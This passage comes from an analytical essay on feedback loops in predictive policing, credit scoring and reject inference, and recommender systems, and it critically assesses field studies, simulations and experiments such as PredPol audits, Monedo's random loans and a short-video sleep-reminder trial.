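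Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, told The Markup that they never passed the predictions to individual officers, so the software could not have created a loop through patrols there, however biased its output was. Jabri's results suggest that patrols elsewhere did respond to predictions, so whether loops formed probably varied by department.

### The defence that only victims report the crimes

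PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told The Markup that some neighbourhoods received more predictions because their residents reported more crime. The company advises police not to include offences without a clear victim, such as drug offences, because officers have too much discretion over them. Not every client followed this advice, and PredPol made nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences for Piscataway, New Jersey. Data on such offences is the kind most likely to amplify a feedback loop.

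The defence has some merit where departments did follow the advice. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites estimates that victims or witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and police at the scene about 6%. In the urn model, a 6% police share is equivalent to giving residents' reports about nine-tenths of the weight. The resulting error is about one percentage point, even when one district has three times as much crime as the other. Feedback of that size would be hard to detect in a real city.

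The 6% is an average over all crimes, though, and the police can influence what residents report, as patrols may have done with Jabri's gunshot calls. Officers also decide which complaints to record and how to classify them. *Improving the Fairness* describes research from Kensington in which police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents. Semsar and colleagues summarise a simulation in which Brantingham tested how such discretion would affect the algorithm. Adding 10% more crimes to the data was enough to shift the fitted model noticeably, but a substantial number had to be removed to have the same effect.

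Victims also report crimes at very different rates, as in the Bogotá simulation, and the direction of the resulting error in an American city is hard to predict. Victims report 61% of aggravated assaults but only 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. In research that Akpinar and colleagues review, the reporting rate for assaults was highest, at 44%, when both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. Neighbourhood poverty was not consistently related to reporting.

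Researchers still have no direct way to correct for uneven reporting. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas and flagging outliers. Police can use the method to decide which areas' reporting to examine, but it does not estimate how much crime goes unreported.

The Baltimore simulation by Semsar and colleagues tests the company's defence more directly, because four of its eight settings included crimes reported by residents, and patrols under PredPol's algorithm grew more unequal in those too. But the simulation gave each officer a 50% chance of detecting a crime, which is hard to reconcile with real records in which police at the scene account for about 6% of reports. It also used the same 40% reporting rate for every neighbourhood, so it leaves out the differences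 in reporting that Akpinar and colleagues studied.

Semsar and colleagues also simulated ordinary hot spot maps, which plot the density of past crimes without forecasting how it will change. Patrols guided by these maps grew more unequal in six of the eight settings when the maps used the latest month of data, and in three when they used a longer history. PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven settings and divided patrols most evenly between Black and white neighbourhoods in five. But the inequality in its patrols tended to grow faster, so a longer simulation might reverse the ranking.

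This comparison affects how to interpret the Los Angeles trial, because the analysts there also worked from records of past crime. If their maps reflected the results of earlier patrols, the algorithm could have matched the analysts on arrests even though both were part of a feedback loop.

### How far the four links hold

No field study appears to have followed all four links of the chain in a single police force. The evidence is strongest at the start of the chain, and there is none for the last link.

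Jabri found evidence in one jurisdiction for the first link, that the decision changes the record. The Markup's audit does not establish whether this link held in most of the others.

Whether records enter the training data, the second link in the loop, depends on the offence. In Jabri's jurisdiction, the model was trained on gunshot calls but not on traffic incidents. In many places the inputs are not public. Akpinar and colleagues give the example of Maricopa County, Arizona, where earlier researchers suspected that a PredPol system in the city of Mesa had used records of biased policing against Latino residents. Those researchers could not reach a firm conclusion because they did not know exactly which data the police had used.

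The third link, that the retrained model decides differently, follows largely from PredPol's published formula. The predicted crime rate in box $n$ at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

where $\mu_n$ is the box's long-run rate and each past crime, at time $t_i$, adds an amount $\theta\omega$ that fades at speed $\omega$. An extra recorded crime therefore raises the box's score. Whether it changes where officers go depends on how close the box is to the cut-off, and none of these field studies measured how often patrols tipped a box over it.

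The fourth link, persistence or growth against a control, is untested, though Jabri's data hint against a strong runaway loop. Over about nine months, the software selected 1,924 different boxes for its original set. Almost half appeared for fewer than six day shifts, and only about 6% for more than 100. A strong runaway loop should settle on the same few boxes, but most of the list kept changing. The small group that stayed may have done so because of feedback or because it had more crime. Telling these apart would require a second model trained on data that the patrols had not affected.

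### Corrections, and where these tools stand now

No police force appears to have adopted the filter that Ensign and colleagues proposed for discovered crimes. PredPol rejected a different correction. In 2018, a team led by one of its founders estimated that the algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents one and a half to two and a half times as much. The team designed a version that reduced these gaps but was somewhat less accurate. MacDonald told The Markup that the company did not use it because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods". The company also did not give the study to its police clients. This version would have evened out patrols between groups, but patrols would still have affected the data.

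Many American departments have dropped the software. Of the 13 agencies that answered The Markup in 2021, 11 had stopped using PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica. Piscataway's police chief called it a "useless tool". The audit quotes departments' reasons for dropping it, none of which concerned feedback loops.

Predictive policing has continued in the United States in other forms. According to Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, 404 Media reported in September 2026 that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data to choose drivers for local police to stop. The results of those stops would be selective labels, but it is unclear whether the units retrain on them.

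British police are expanding their use of AI. SPRITE+ Hub's *Policing and AI* lists crime hot spot prediction among current uses, and IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) describes plans for a national centre, aimed mainly at speeding up investigations and paperwork. Jorgensen and colleagues describe the UK's rules as mostly voluntary. Central government departments must publish details of their algorithmic tools, but police forces do not have to, and the public register had only two police entries as of 2025. National guidance tells forces to check for racial disparities but does not explain how, and forces rarely carry out or publish such evaluations.

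Jorgensen and colleagues also asked a workshop of 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to rate 13 uses of AI. All the groups that rated hot spot prediction considered it a medium risk, acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. Every group that rated the prediction of individuals' future offending rejected it.

The EU's AI Act prohibits some police uses of AI and classifies others as high-risk, which brings duties such as impact assessments and human oversight. Critics cited by Jorgensen and colleagues argue that the Act's exceptions for law enforcement are broad enough to permit much of what it appears to restrict. Article 15, the Act's provision on feedback loops, lets developers decide how to reduce them.

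## What happens when only approved borrowers produce repayment data?

Residents report some crimes that police officers did not discover, but lenders have no similar source of data on loans they never made. The first of the four links is therefore nearly automatic in lending. Evidence is needed on how much the missing outcomes distort the next model and whether the distortion lasts.

Lenders call these models scorecards. To build one, an analyst takes past loans, marks each as repaid or defaulted, and fits weights to the features on the application, such as income, occupation and existing debts. A standard method, logistic regression, estimates the probability of default as

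$$P(\text{default}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k)}}$$

where the $x$ values are the applicant's features and the $b$ values are the weights. The lender approves anyone whose estimated probability falls below a cut-off. Verstraeten and Van den Poel (2005), in *The Impact of Sample Bias on Consumer Credit Scoring Performance and Profitability*, studied a Belgian mail-order company that sold furniture, jewellery and other goods on credit, with a cut-off of 4%. The company had used the same scorecard for six years before updating it, so a loop in lending can turn very slowly.

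### Same form, different borrowers

Approved applicants can differ from refused ones even when their recorded features are identical. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, give the example of staff who reject an applicant because of a court judgment over debt, whatever the scorecard recommends. Suppose 100 people fill in the form identically, and staff find judgments against 40 of them and refuse those 40. Of the 60 who are approved, 90% repay, but only 60% of the refused applicants would have. The next scorecard trains only on the approved applicants, so it estimates a repayment rate of 90%, when the true rate for all 100 is 78%. Weighting some loans more than others cannot fix this, because the two groups' forms are identical.

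Statisticians call such outcomes "missing not at random." If the lender had decided only on recorded features, approved and refused applicants with the same features would repay at the same rate, and the outcomes would be missing at random. That problem is easier, but the lender would still have to extrapolate for applicants whose combination of features it had never approved.

### How the gap can grow

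Suppose a lender retrains once a year on the previous year's loans, and lends to any group in which at least 80% of borrowers repaid. Group A takes out 1,000 loans a year and group B takes out 25. In both groups, 90% of applicants would repay. Chance alone will almost never push group A's repayment rate below 80%. Group B's rate drops below 80% if six or more of its 25 borrowers default, which has a 3.3% chance of happening in any one year. After such a year, the lender stops lending to group B. It then has no new loans from the group, so it keeps its last estimate and never learns that the low rate was due to chance.

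The probability that the lender has shut out group B is 29% after ten retrainings and 49% after twenty. If the lender has many small groups like B, it can expect to have mistakenly shut out the same shares of them. If it kept making 25 loans a year to group B even when the group didn't qualify, the group would nearly always qualify again the following year.

Real scorecards pool information across groups and usually draw on several years of loans, both of which make such accidents rarer. Verstraeten and Van den Poel call a related danger "population drainage". Strictly speaking, a new scorecard is valid only for the kinds of applicant that the old one accepted. If the lender respects that limit, it keeps refusing everyone it refused before, and its customer base shrinks with each new model.

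### A simulated lender that retrains 500 times

Kozodoi and colleagues simulated the whole cycle with artificial applicants. The lender starts with no loans of its own, so it chooses its first borrowers using one informative feature, which stands in for a score from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from many lenders. The lender trains a scorecard on those loans, uses it to choose from the next batch of applicants, adds the new outcomes and retrains, repeating this 500 times. They also train a second scorecard on all applicants' outcomes, including those of refused applicants, which only a simulation can supply. This second scorecard is never used to choose borrowers, so it serves as the control needed to identify a persistent error.

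The scorecard trained on approved applicants improved as its data grew but never caught up with the control. When Kozodoi and colleagues used each scorecard to select the safest 20–40% of new applicants, the default rate among those selected was on average six percentage points higher than with the control. The control stopped improving after about 100 rounds while the other scorecard kept improving, so the gap narrowed. Part of the gap may reflect the control's larger training set. The simulated lender also approves a fixed share of every batch, which rules out the kind of shrinkage that shut out group B.

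Testing the scorecard only on approved borrowers, as a real lender would, produced a far larger error. That test predicted a default rate of about 1.4% among newly approved applicants, but the true rate was about 21%.

### Loans that Monedo approved at random

The same study includes a sample of loans that a real lender made without looking at the score, which is rare in research on credit scoring. Monedo, an online lender, made small consumer loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019. The data cover 39,579 applications that it approved after scoring, 18,047 that it refused, and 1,967 that it approved at random to obtain a representative test sample. A loan counts as bad if the borrower fell at least three months behind.

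Of the ordinary approved loans, 39% went bad, compared with 66% of the random ones. The random sample therefore produced roughly 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have. Monedo had historically approved 20–40% of applicants. If the random loans are representative of all applicants, between 73% and 84% of the people it refused would have defaulted. Most refusals were therefore correct, but 16–27% of the people refused would have repaid.

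The random loans also provide evidence for the third link, that the model decides differently because of the filtered record. Kozodoi and colleagues fitted one simple scorecard to the approved loans and another to the random ones. The weights differed, and one of the five most important features had the opposite sign. The scorecard from the random loans predicted better on all four of their measures, although Monedo had twenty times as many approved loans. If the random loans came from particular months, their scorecard could have had some advantage in predicting other loans from those months. The comparison also covers only one point in time, so it doesn't show whether the gap widened or narrowed as Monedo retrained.

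### Guessing the missing outcomes

The crudest form of reject inference marks every refused applicant as a defaulter and adds them all to the training data. Other forms use the existing scorecard's predictions, sometimes with a penalty for having been refused, or the applicant's credit bureau score.

Kozodoi and colleagues designed a more selective procedure. It discards refused applicants who look very unlike the approved ones, because guesses about them would be unreliable, and those who look nearly the same, because they add little. A simple model then labels only the cases where its prediction is most extreme, marking more as bad than good. A more powerful model trains on the approved loans plus these guessed labels, and the cycle repeats until estimated performance stops improving.

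They tested each method on the random loans, again letting the scorecard choose the safest 20–40%:

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | Default rate among those the scorecard would approve |
|---|---|
| Mark all as defaulters | 31.4% |
| Label by credit bureau score | 25.1% |
| Leave them out | 23.9% |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to approved applicants who resemble them | 23.5% |
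| Selective labelling | 22.1% |

Most of the ten methods tested did no better overall than leaving refused applicants out. The best one cut defaults by 1.8 percentage points, which is useful to a large lender but far from enough to remove the problem. In the simulation, it recovered about a quarter of the loss. It worked best there when it labelled only a small share of the refused applicants, about 9% on most measures. Labelling all of them made the training data resemble the applicant population, but wrong labels cancelled out much of the benefit.

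Reject inference is meant to weaken the feedback loop but can strengthen it, because it uses a model trained on approved borrowers to guess whether rejected applicants would have repaid. If that model wrongly predicts that recent immigrants will default, some of its most confident guesses will label immigrants as defaulters, and the next model will train on those labels as if they were observed outcomes.

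### The 8% profit gain

Kozodoi and colleagues gained more from correcting the evaluation than from correcting the training. Their method adds refused applicants to the test set and randomly draws an outcome for each, using the old scorecard's default probability. It repeats the draw many times and averages the new scorecard's performance across the draws. On Monedo's random loans, this reduced the typical error in the predicted default rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. *Sample selection bias in credit scoring models* (Banasik, Crook and Thomas, 2003) had earlier found a similar discrepancy at a real lender where the outcomes for refused applicants were known.

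Better evaluation helps a lender decide how many applicants to approve, and Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that this raises profit by about 8%. The evidence for that figure is much weaker than for the rest of the study. It comes from a model of a lender's finances based on statistics for American payday loans, not from Monedo's accounts. In the model, the average loan is $375 at 17.33% interest, and the lender loses half of what each defaulter owes. The gain of $29.27 per loan is 8% of the sum lent, not of the profit, and even a fully repaid loan earns only $65. The gain is also larger than the maximum the paper gives elsewhere, which is 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan.

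The terms don't match Monedo's past lending either. Under them, with 39% of loans going bad, the company would have lost about $21 per loan. The comparison between the two remedies still holds, since reject inference is worth only $2.97 per loan in the same model. It makes sense that fixing the forecast is worth more, because a lender that expects a 1% default rate when the rate will be 21% will approve far too many people.

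### A self-training scorecard in silent mode

The software company Intuit lends to small businesses that use its accounting program. In *Combating Sampling Bias*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe a scorecard for these loans that predicts whether refused applicants would have repaid, then adds its most confident predictions to its training data. They report that the scorecard could approve up to 8.8% more applicants at a similar default rate.

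In tests on past applications, the gain was small. With the default rate held at 2.5%, the self-training scorecard would have approved 54.3% of applicants, against 52.9% for the ordinary one, and few of the differences between methods were statistically significant. Intuit deployed both scorecards in March 2021. In early results, with the default rate at 3% among applicants whose outcomes were known, estimated approvals rose from 70.7% to 76.9%, a relative increase of 8.8%. The sample had about 10,000 applications but only a few hundred completed loans.

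Intuit deployed the new scorecard in silent mode, logging its scores but using only the ordinary scorecard's to make lending decisions. No business received a loan because of the new scorecard, so nobody observed whether the extra borrowers it would have approved would repay. Liao and colleagues assumed that applicants without known outcomes were three times as likely to default as those with known outcomes, which gave both scorecards an estimated default rate of 5.1%.

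Those numbers imply that about 35% of the applicants each scorecard would have approved had no known outcome. If these applicants were five times as risky, both default rates would be about 7.2%. Their assumed risk also affects the paper's claim that the self-training scorecard could approve 39% more applicants than Intuit's actual lending policy at the same risk, because that claim compares the policy's observed default rate of 5.2% with an estimated rate for the scorecard. The design can indicate whether the new scorecard ranks known borrowers better, and the scorecard does seem to rank them slightly better. The design cannot test whether the new scorecard breaks a feedback loop, because the scorecard made no lending decisions and so produced no repayment data.

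More recent work still relies on guessed outcomes. In *Exploration-Exploitation for Reject Inference*, Ding and Sykes (2026) propose using disagreement among their current models to choose which refused applicants to assign guessed outcomes to. They plan to test this on American and Chinese loan data. They call the method exploration, but a bandit algorithm would explore by making the loan.

### Lenders that said yes anyway

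The Belgian mail-order company did make such loans, though not to collect data. Its staff reviewed many orders by hand and could overrule the scorecard. Between July 2000 and February 2002, they accepted 2,009 orders the scorecard had refused. Of these, 5.3% defaulted, compared with 1.7% of the orders the scorecard had accepted. Verstraeten and Van den Poel counted an order as a default once the company sent a third payment reminder.

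They used these orders to estimate how much a lender could gain from knowing whether refused customers would repay. A scorecard trained only on accepted orders was clearly worse at ranking the refused ones. But replacing some of the accepted orders in the training data with refused ones, while keeping the total the same and reselecting the features, raised profit by only 1%. They treat this as an upper limit on what perfect reject inference could earn the company.

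The ceiling may be too low. Staff used their judgement to pick these 2,009 orders from those the scorecard had refused and turned down the other 3,228, so the accepted ones were probably safer. The scorecard also approved 87% of orders, which left few outcomes missing. When Verstraeten and Van den Poel lowered the approval rate to 70% by treating the riskier accepted orders as refusals, the gain rose to 3%. Kozodoi and colleagues likewise found in their simulation that selective data did the most damage when approval rates were low. The Belgian study documents its order counts and default rates well, but the company kept its profits confidential, so the gains are known only as percentages.

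Provost and Fawcett describe the most famous case in the opening chapter of *Data Science for Business* (2013). Around 1990, Signet, a small bank in Virginia, let two consultants, Richard Fairbank and Nigel Morris, rebuild its credit card business. They wanted to predict how profitable each customer would be under different terms, but banks had data only on terms they had already offered, and only for customers their existing models had approved. Signet therefore randomly varied the terms it offered customers. The share of card balances it wrote off rose from 2.9%, among the lowest in the industry, to almost 6%, and the losses went on for a few years. The card business later became so profitable that Signet spun it off as Capital One, which reportedly ran 45,000 such tests in 2000.

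ABA Banking Journal (2017) supports the outline of this account. It reports that cards at the time typically carried 19.8% interest and a $20 annual fee for everyone, and that Fairbank and Morris pitched their ideas to 20 banks without success before Signet took them on. The loss figures are less well supported, because Provost and Fawcett give no direct source for them, only a footnote to two other works on Capital One.

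The Signet case also fits this problem less closely than its fame suggests. The bank randomised the terms of its cards, but the account does not establish that it randomly approved people it would otherwise have refused. No comparison group kept the old models. Capital One's success may owe as much to new products, such as low introductory rates on transferred balances, as to the data, and the American recession of 1990–91 could explain some of the early losses. The story is decent evidence that a bank once paid heavily for data and thought it worthwhile, but we can infer little from it about how much the data improved later decisions.

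### The credit bureau's loop

When a lender refuses an applicant, it can't record whether that person would have repaid. The refusal may also change what other lenders see in the applicant's credit bureau file. These are separate feedback loops, and a remedy for one may do little for the other.

The feedback loop weakens when other lenders approve applicants the first lender refused. The credit bureau receives those applicants' repayment records, which the first lender can buy and use for training. Barakova, Glennon and Palvia examine this practice in *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, using a nationally representative sample of bureau records, and find that ignoring refused applicants significantly affects forecast accuracy.

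These substitute outcomes are sometimes wrong and often missing. Intuit compared them with its own records for loans where it had both, and they agreed 97% of the time. But customers had repaid Intuit without trouble on about a third of the loans that the bureau data marked as bad. More seriously, bureau outcomes exist only for people whom some lender approved. If all lenders rely on similar bureau scores, they will tend to refuse the same applicants, and no lender will have repayment data on them to sell.

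Someone who is refused credit can end up with a thin file, one with few or no past accounts. Pagan and colleagues classify this as a feature loop, because the decision changes the measurements of the person. The loop can operate without retraining. A lender whose model never changed would still refuse the applicant next year if the file remained empty, but might approve them if another lender's loan had filled it. Random approvals by one lender would correct that lender's scorecard, but would help only the few people who received those loans build up a file.

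Mirpourian (2024) says in *Tackling Credit Fairness and Missed Business Opportunities with Reject Inference*, a report for the non-profit Women's World Banking, that mistaken refusals worsen people's credit histories and so make the next refusal more likely. This is plausible, since a refused applicant who would have repaid loses a chance to prove it, but Mirpourian offers no causal evidence. People with little credit history may also have lower incomes or less stable work, so repeated refusals do not establish that the first one caused the later ones.

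A loan could also damage a borrower's credit history. Two thirds of Monedo's randomly approved borrowers fell at least three months behind, and if a lender reports such arrears, the borrower's file gets worse. Refusal may well have protected the credit history of most people Monedo turned down, while denying a minority the loan that would have improved theirs. To measure either effect, a researcher would have to compare the bureau files of randomly approved applicants, some years later, with those of similar applicants who went through the normal process. Monedo's random approvals could have supported such a comparison, but Kozodoi and colleagues used them to test scorecards.

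## Do recommender systems train themselves on the choices they created?

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, songs, products or places to show each person. People can react only to what they see, so the system's choices shape the data it collects. A video platform gains new data with every swipe, and platforms routinely retrain on such data, whereas a lender may keep the same scorecard for years. The open questions are whether the retrained system recommends different things because of its own earlier choices, and whether the difference lasts.

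### From candidate videos to the next model

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe how one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, recommends videos. When someone opens the app, the system narrows billions of videos to several million candidates. For each, it predicts how long the person would watch and whether they would like or share the video. It combines these predictions into one score, with weights that reflect the platform's business goals, and sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the phone. Each video fills the screen and plays automatically, so the person either watches it or swipes it away. These reactions update the person's embedding, a list of numbers that represents their tastes, and become training data for later versions of the model.

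A typical user receives about 400 videos a day and watches 120 of them for at least five seconds. The platform records the user's reaction only to the videos it shows, not to the millions it leaves out. If the system gives cooking videos a low score for a viewer who would enjoy them, that viewer never receives one, so nothing in the new data contradicts the score, as with the lender's refused applicants. Some platforms deliberately show a few low-scoring videos to find such errors.

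Recommenders have an advantage over lenders because they can learn about one user from others. If viewers with similar histories watch cooking videos, the system may score those videos higher for someone who has never seen one. This helps less when the system withholds cooking videos from everyone with similar histories.

Some training methods make the problem worse. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) includes a common one, Bayesian personalised ranking, which compares items a person has interacted with to items they have not. It can therefore treat an item the person never saw as one they passed over, much as the crudest form of reject inference treats every refused applicant as a defaulter.

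### The sleep-reminder experiment

Luo and colleagues analysed a randomised experiment that the Chinese platform ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. For a campaign against late-night use, 28 celebrities recorded short videos, generally under thirty seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its registered users to a treatment group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a bonus $b$ to the score of every reminder video for these users:

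$$\text{score} = f(\text{user}, \text{video}, \text{context}) + b$$

The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear in a user's feed, and it ended for that user after the first reminder appeared. The other 90% of users kept the ordinary ranking. Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 people from each group for about two months.

During the campaign, 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Contrary to the campaign's aim, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video ranking does not control, did not change. Use also did not change among people who never opened the app at night, which suggests that the bonus worked as designed.

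The increases also outlasted the campaign. A separate analysis by week gives these differences between the groups:

| Period | Total use | Use between 1 and 5 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +2.1% | +13.8% |
| 1 week later | +0.9% | +6.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +0.9% | +5.0% |
| 6 weeks later | +0.9% | +4.8% |
| 8 weeks later | no detectable difference | +3.6% |

The late-night effect is statistically clear in every week. The evidence on total use is weaker, since the difference was not significant at the 5% level in three of the first six weeks after the campaign. The reminders may have worked as intended on users who had not opened the app at night in the week before the experiment. Their late-night use fell slightly, although that estimate is only marginally significant.

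The treatment group's feeds changed too. Games made up 3.9% of the control group's recommendations and roughly 4.1% of the treatment group's, a relative increase of about 4%, both during the campaign and over the next eight weeks. The shares of anime and sport also rose, while those of books, cars and current affairs fell. The categories that gained most tended to be those that, before the experiment, had often appeared in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos.

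Luo and colleagues conclude that the campaign acted as "forced exploration". In their account, the system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and rarely showed them any. The bonus exposed these users to one, their reactions showed that they were interested, and the system changed its later recommendations.

Their mathematical model explains why ordinary data might not have corrected the error. Let $m_0$ be the system's current estimate of a user's interest and $\theta$ the true interest. On average, new data move the estimate to

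$$m = (1-\omega)\,m_0 + \omega\,\theta$$

where $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the data are more informative. Changing the recommendations has a cost, so the platform does it only if $m$ is far enough from $m_0$. Suppose the estimate is 0.2, the true interest is 0.6, and the platform ignores changes of 0.1 or less. Routine viewing includes hardly any celebrity videos, so $\omega$ might be 0.1. The estimate then rises only to 0.24 and nothing changes. If the campaign raises $\omega$ to 0.5, the estimate reaches 0.4 and the platform recommends more celebrity videos.

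### Could one video have had this effect?

Each treated user received at most one boosted reminder, and more than four fifths of the treatment group received none. Luo and colleagues report that the reminder was one in 400 of a day's recommendations, but over the eight-day campaign it was about one in 3,200.

The bonus raised the share of people who saw a reminder by 16.2 percentage points. If it affected only the people who saw a reminder because of it, dividing the group's average effect by 0.162 gives the effect on them, an increase of 91% in late-night use and 13% in total use. Luo and colleagues' own estimates for exposed users are nearly the same, at 93% and 13.5%. If people in the sample spent the platform's typical 1.8 hours a day on the app, one clip of less than thirty seconds added about 15 minutes a day to an exposed user's total.

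The 93% probably overstates how much these people changed. It is their extra late-night use as a percentage of the average for all users, including the third who never opened the app at night during the campaign. People who saw a reminder were probably heavy night users, since every visit gave the system another chance to show one. If they normally used the app at night three times as much as the average user, their use rose by about 31%, though the 15 minutes a day would still need explaining.

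I don't see how the system could have learned so much from one reaction. My example of the model assumed the campaign raised $\omega$ to 0.5, but one video among thousands would normally move an estimate far less.

The system could have learned more by pooling the reactions of everyone who saw a reminder. But it would then also have applied what it learned to similar people in the control group, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

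The timing also fits poorly with the retraining explanation. The effect on late-night use was largest during the campaign and had halved a week later, and the shift towards games was already complete in the campaign week. Because the platform updates its models in batches, changes caused by retraining should build up more gradually, unless the batches were very frequent.

The changes in the feeds also don't quite fit the account. Celebrity entertainment should have gained the most if the system had discovered a hidden taste for celebrities, but its share rose by only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, far less than that of games. Luo and colleagues also compared users by how many celebrity videos they had received beforehand. Celebrity recommendations rose most for users who had received a middling number, about whom the system plausibly had most to learn, but the differences between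 the groups are not statistically significant.

The reminders could instead have changed the users. The novelty of a celebrity speaking directly to the viewer might explain the initial jump, and a new habit of staying up later could explain why the effect faded slowly. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would repeat old viewing patterns instead of reshaping feeds across 38 categories. However, the platform's ranking depends partly on the time of day, so an unchanged model may show a different mix of videos to people who start watching later at night. A recommender also follows real changes in taste, so researchers cannot tell from a change in the feed whether the user or the system changed first.

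Luo and colleagues also consider whether the reminders worked as advertising for celebrity content. They found that people became more likely to watch the videos they received in almost every category, whether or not it was related to celebrities. They attribute this to videos being better matched to people within each category, but the data would look much the same if people had become more eager to watch. The reminders had no effect on live streams, which suggests that people didn't become more attached to the app as a whole, but they could still have formed a habit of watching short videos at night.

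Even if the recommender did respond, retraining may not have been the cause. A new reaction can change a user's embedding, and therefore their feed, without changing the rest of the model. In the classification by Pagan and colleagues, that would be a feature loop.

The experiment is good evidence that a brief change in recommendations can alter behaviour and feeds for weeks. It doesn't show whether retraining was responsible, because the control group's model was retraining too. Adding a group with no ranked feed, like the one Twitter kept, would not settle this either, since removing the feed removes the recommendations as well as the retraining. The platform would need a third group that receives the same bonus, and it would have to delete that group's reactions to the reminders from both their embeddings and the training data. If the effects faded equally fast in that group, what the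 system learned from those reactions would not explain why the effects lasted.

### Preference amplification at Facebook

Researchers at Facebook and Harvard studied a loop in which recommendations change people's tastes. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, assume that people come to like an item a little more than the system predicts if its score is positive, and a little less if its score is negative. For an item with score $s$, the system predicts that the user will like it with probability $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The true probability is

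$$\pi = \sigma(s) + \gamma\,\alpha\,r(s), \qquad r(s) \approx 2.33\,s\,e^{-s^2}$$

where $\gamma$ measures how impressionable the user is and $\alpha$ is the distance from $\sigma(s)$ to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The function $r$ is largest for moderate scores, because people with firm opinions change less.

For a user with $\gamma = 0.5$ and an item with a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance that the user will like the item, but the true chance is 79%. The system records the user's reactions and raises the score, but by the time its prediction reaches 79%, the true chance is 85%. For an item with a score of −0.5, the prediction is 38% and the true chance is 21%, so the score keeps falling.

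Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, the average update always moves the user's profile further from neutral. The updates stop only at a profile that gives every item a score of zero, and even the smallest departure from that profile grows. This result follows closely from the assumption that the user's reactions are always more extreme than the system's predictions, so the predictions never match them.

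This result does not depend on missing data. The proof holds even for a system that recommends items almost at random, so exploration alone would not stop the amplification. In simulations, though, systems that concentrated on the highest-scoring items narrowed their recommendations faster.

Those simulations used 100,000 artificial items, as well as films and songs with profiles estimated from real ratings, but the users' later reactions were always simulated. Predictions drifted towards 0 or 1, and the recommendations concentrated on items that resembled each user's original tastes. In one test, 1% of the items represented problematic content, and the users started with some interest in it. The system recommended this content more and more often, even when Kalimeris and colleagues cut its share of the catalogue to 0.1%. Recommendations reached it through ordinary items that resembled it.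 Updating the profiles more slowly weakened the effect.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They identified people for whom more than 25% of the videos they saw in a week probably contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. Facebook multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for about 37,000 of these people and left the scores unchanged for a control group of the same size. The treatment group saw progressively less of this content than the control group, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

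This suggests that the ordinary system had been showing these people so much borderline content that it reduced even their engagement. A feedback loop could have caused that, but so could a model that had overrated the content from the start. The experiment tested a remedy and had no frozen-model control, so it isn't evidence that people's tastes drifted, as assumed, or that retraining amplified the drift.

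### Do these loops narrow what people choose?

More recent studies cover whole markets rather than single users, and their results appear to conflict, partly because individual and collective diversity can move in opposite directions. If a shop recommends the same coffee to all its customers, each may buy a wider range of products than before, while their purchases become more alike.

In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated a shop based on the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people. The recommender retrained every month for two years, and the researchers varied how often customers followed its suggestions. Customers who always followed them spread their purchases more evenly across the products they bought than customers who never did. But under most algorithms, total sales became more concentrated on a few products.

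The same group reached a more pessimistic conclusion in a 2026 study that simulated Amazon shoppers and listeners on the music service Last.fm, again for two years. Simulated users who followed recommendations more often still ended with more even consumption than those who followed them less often, but everyone's consumption became less even over time. Barlacchi and colleagues therefore call the gain in individual diversity illusory and attribute the decline to the feedback loop.

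Their own control casts doubt on this. They report the decline at every tested rate of following recommendations, including zero. If consumption also becomes less even among people who ignore the recommender, something else must cause at least part of the decline. The most likely cause is the model of how people choose for themselves, which draws 40% of the options from a person's past favourites and another 40% from items popular with everyone. The comparison with people who never follow recommendations is better evidence of the recommender's effect, and it suggests that the recommender makes consumption more even.

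Both studies also measure individual diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a person buys every item in their history equally often and approaches 1 when a single item dominates. Someone who buys coffee ten times and tea ten times scores 0. Someone who buys coffee ten times and ten other products once each scores 0.41, and so counts as less diverse despite buying eleven products instead of two. The results therefore show how evenly people spread their purchases, but provide little evidence about whether they discover anything new.

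Results from field experiments also conflict. Barlacchi and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment at an online retailer in which recommendations raised individual diversity and lowered collective diversity. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* that an experiment on Spotify found the reverse. Both results may be right, since people shop for household goods and listen to music in different ways.

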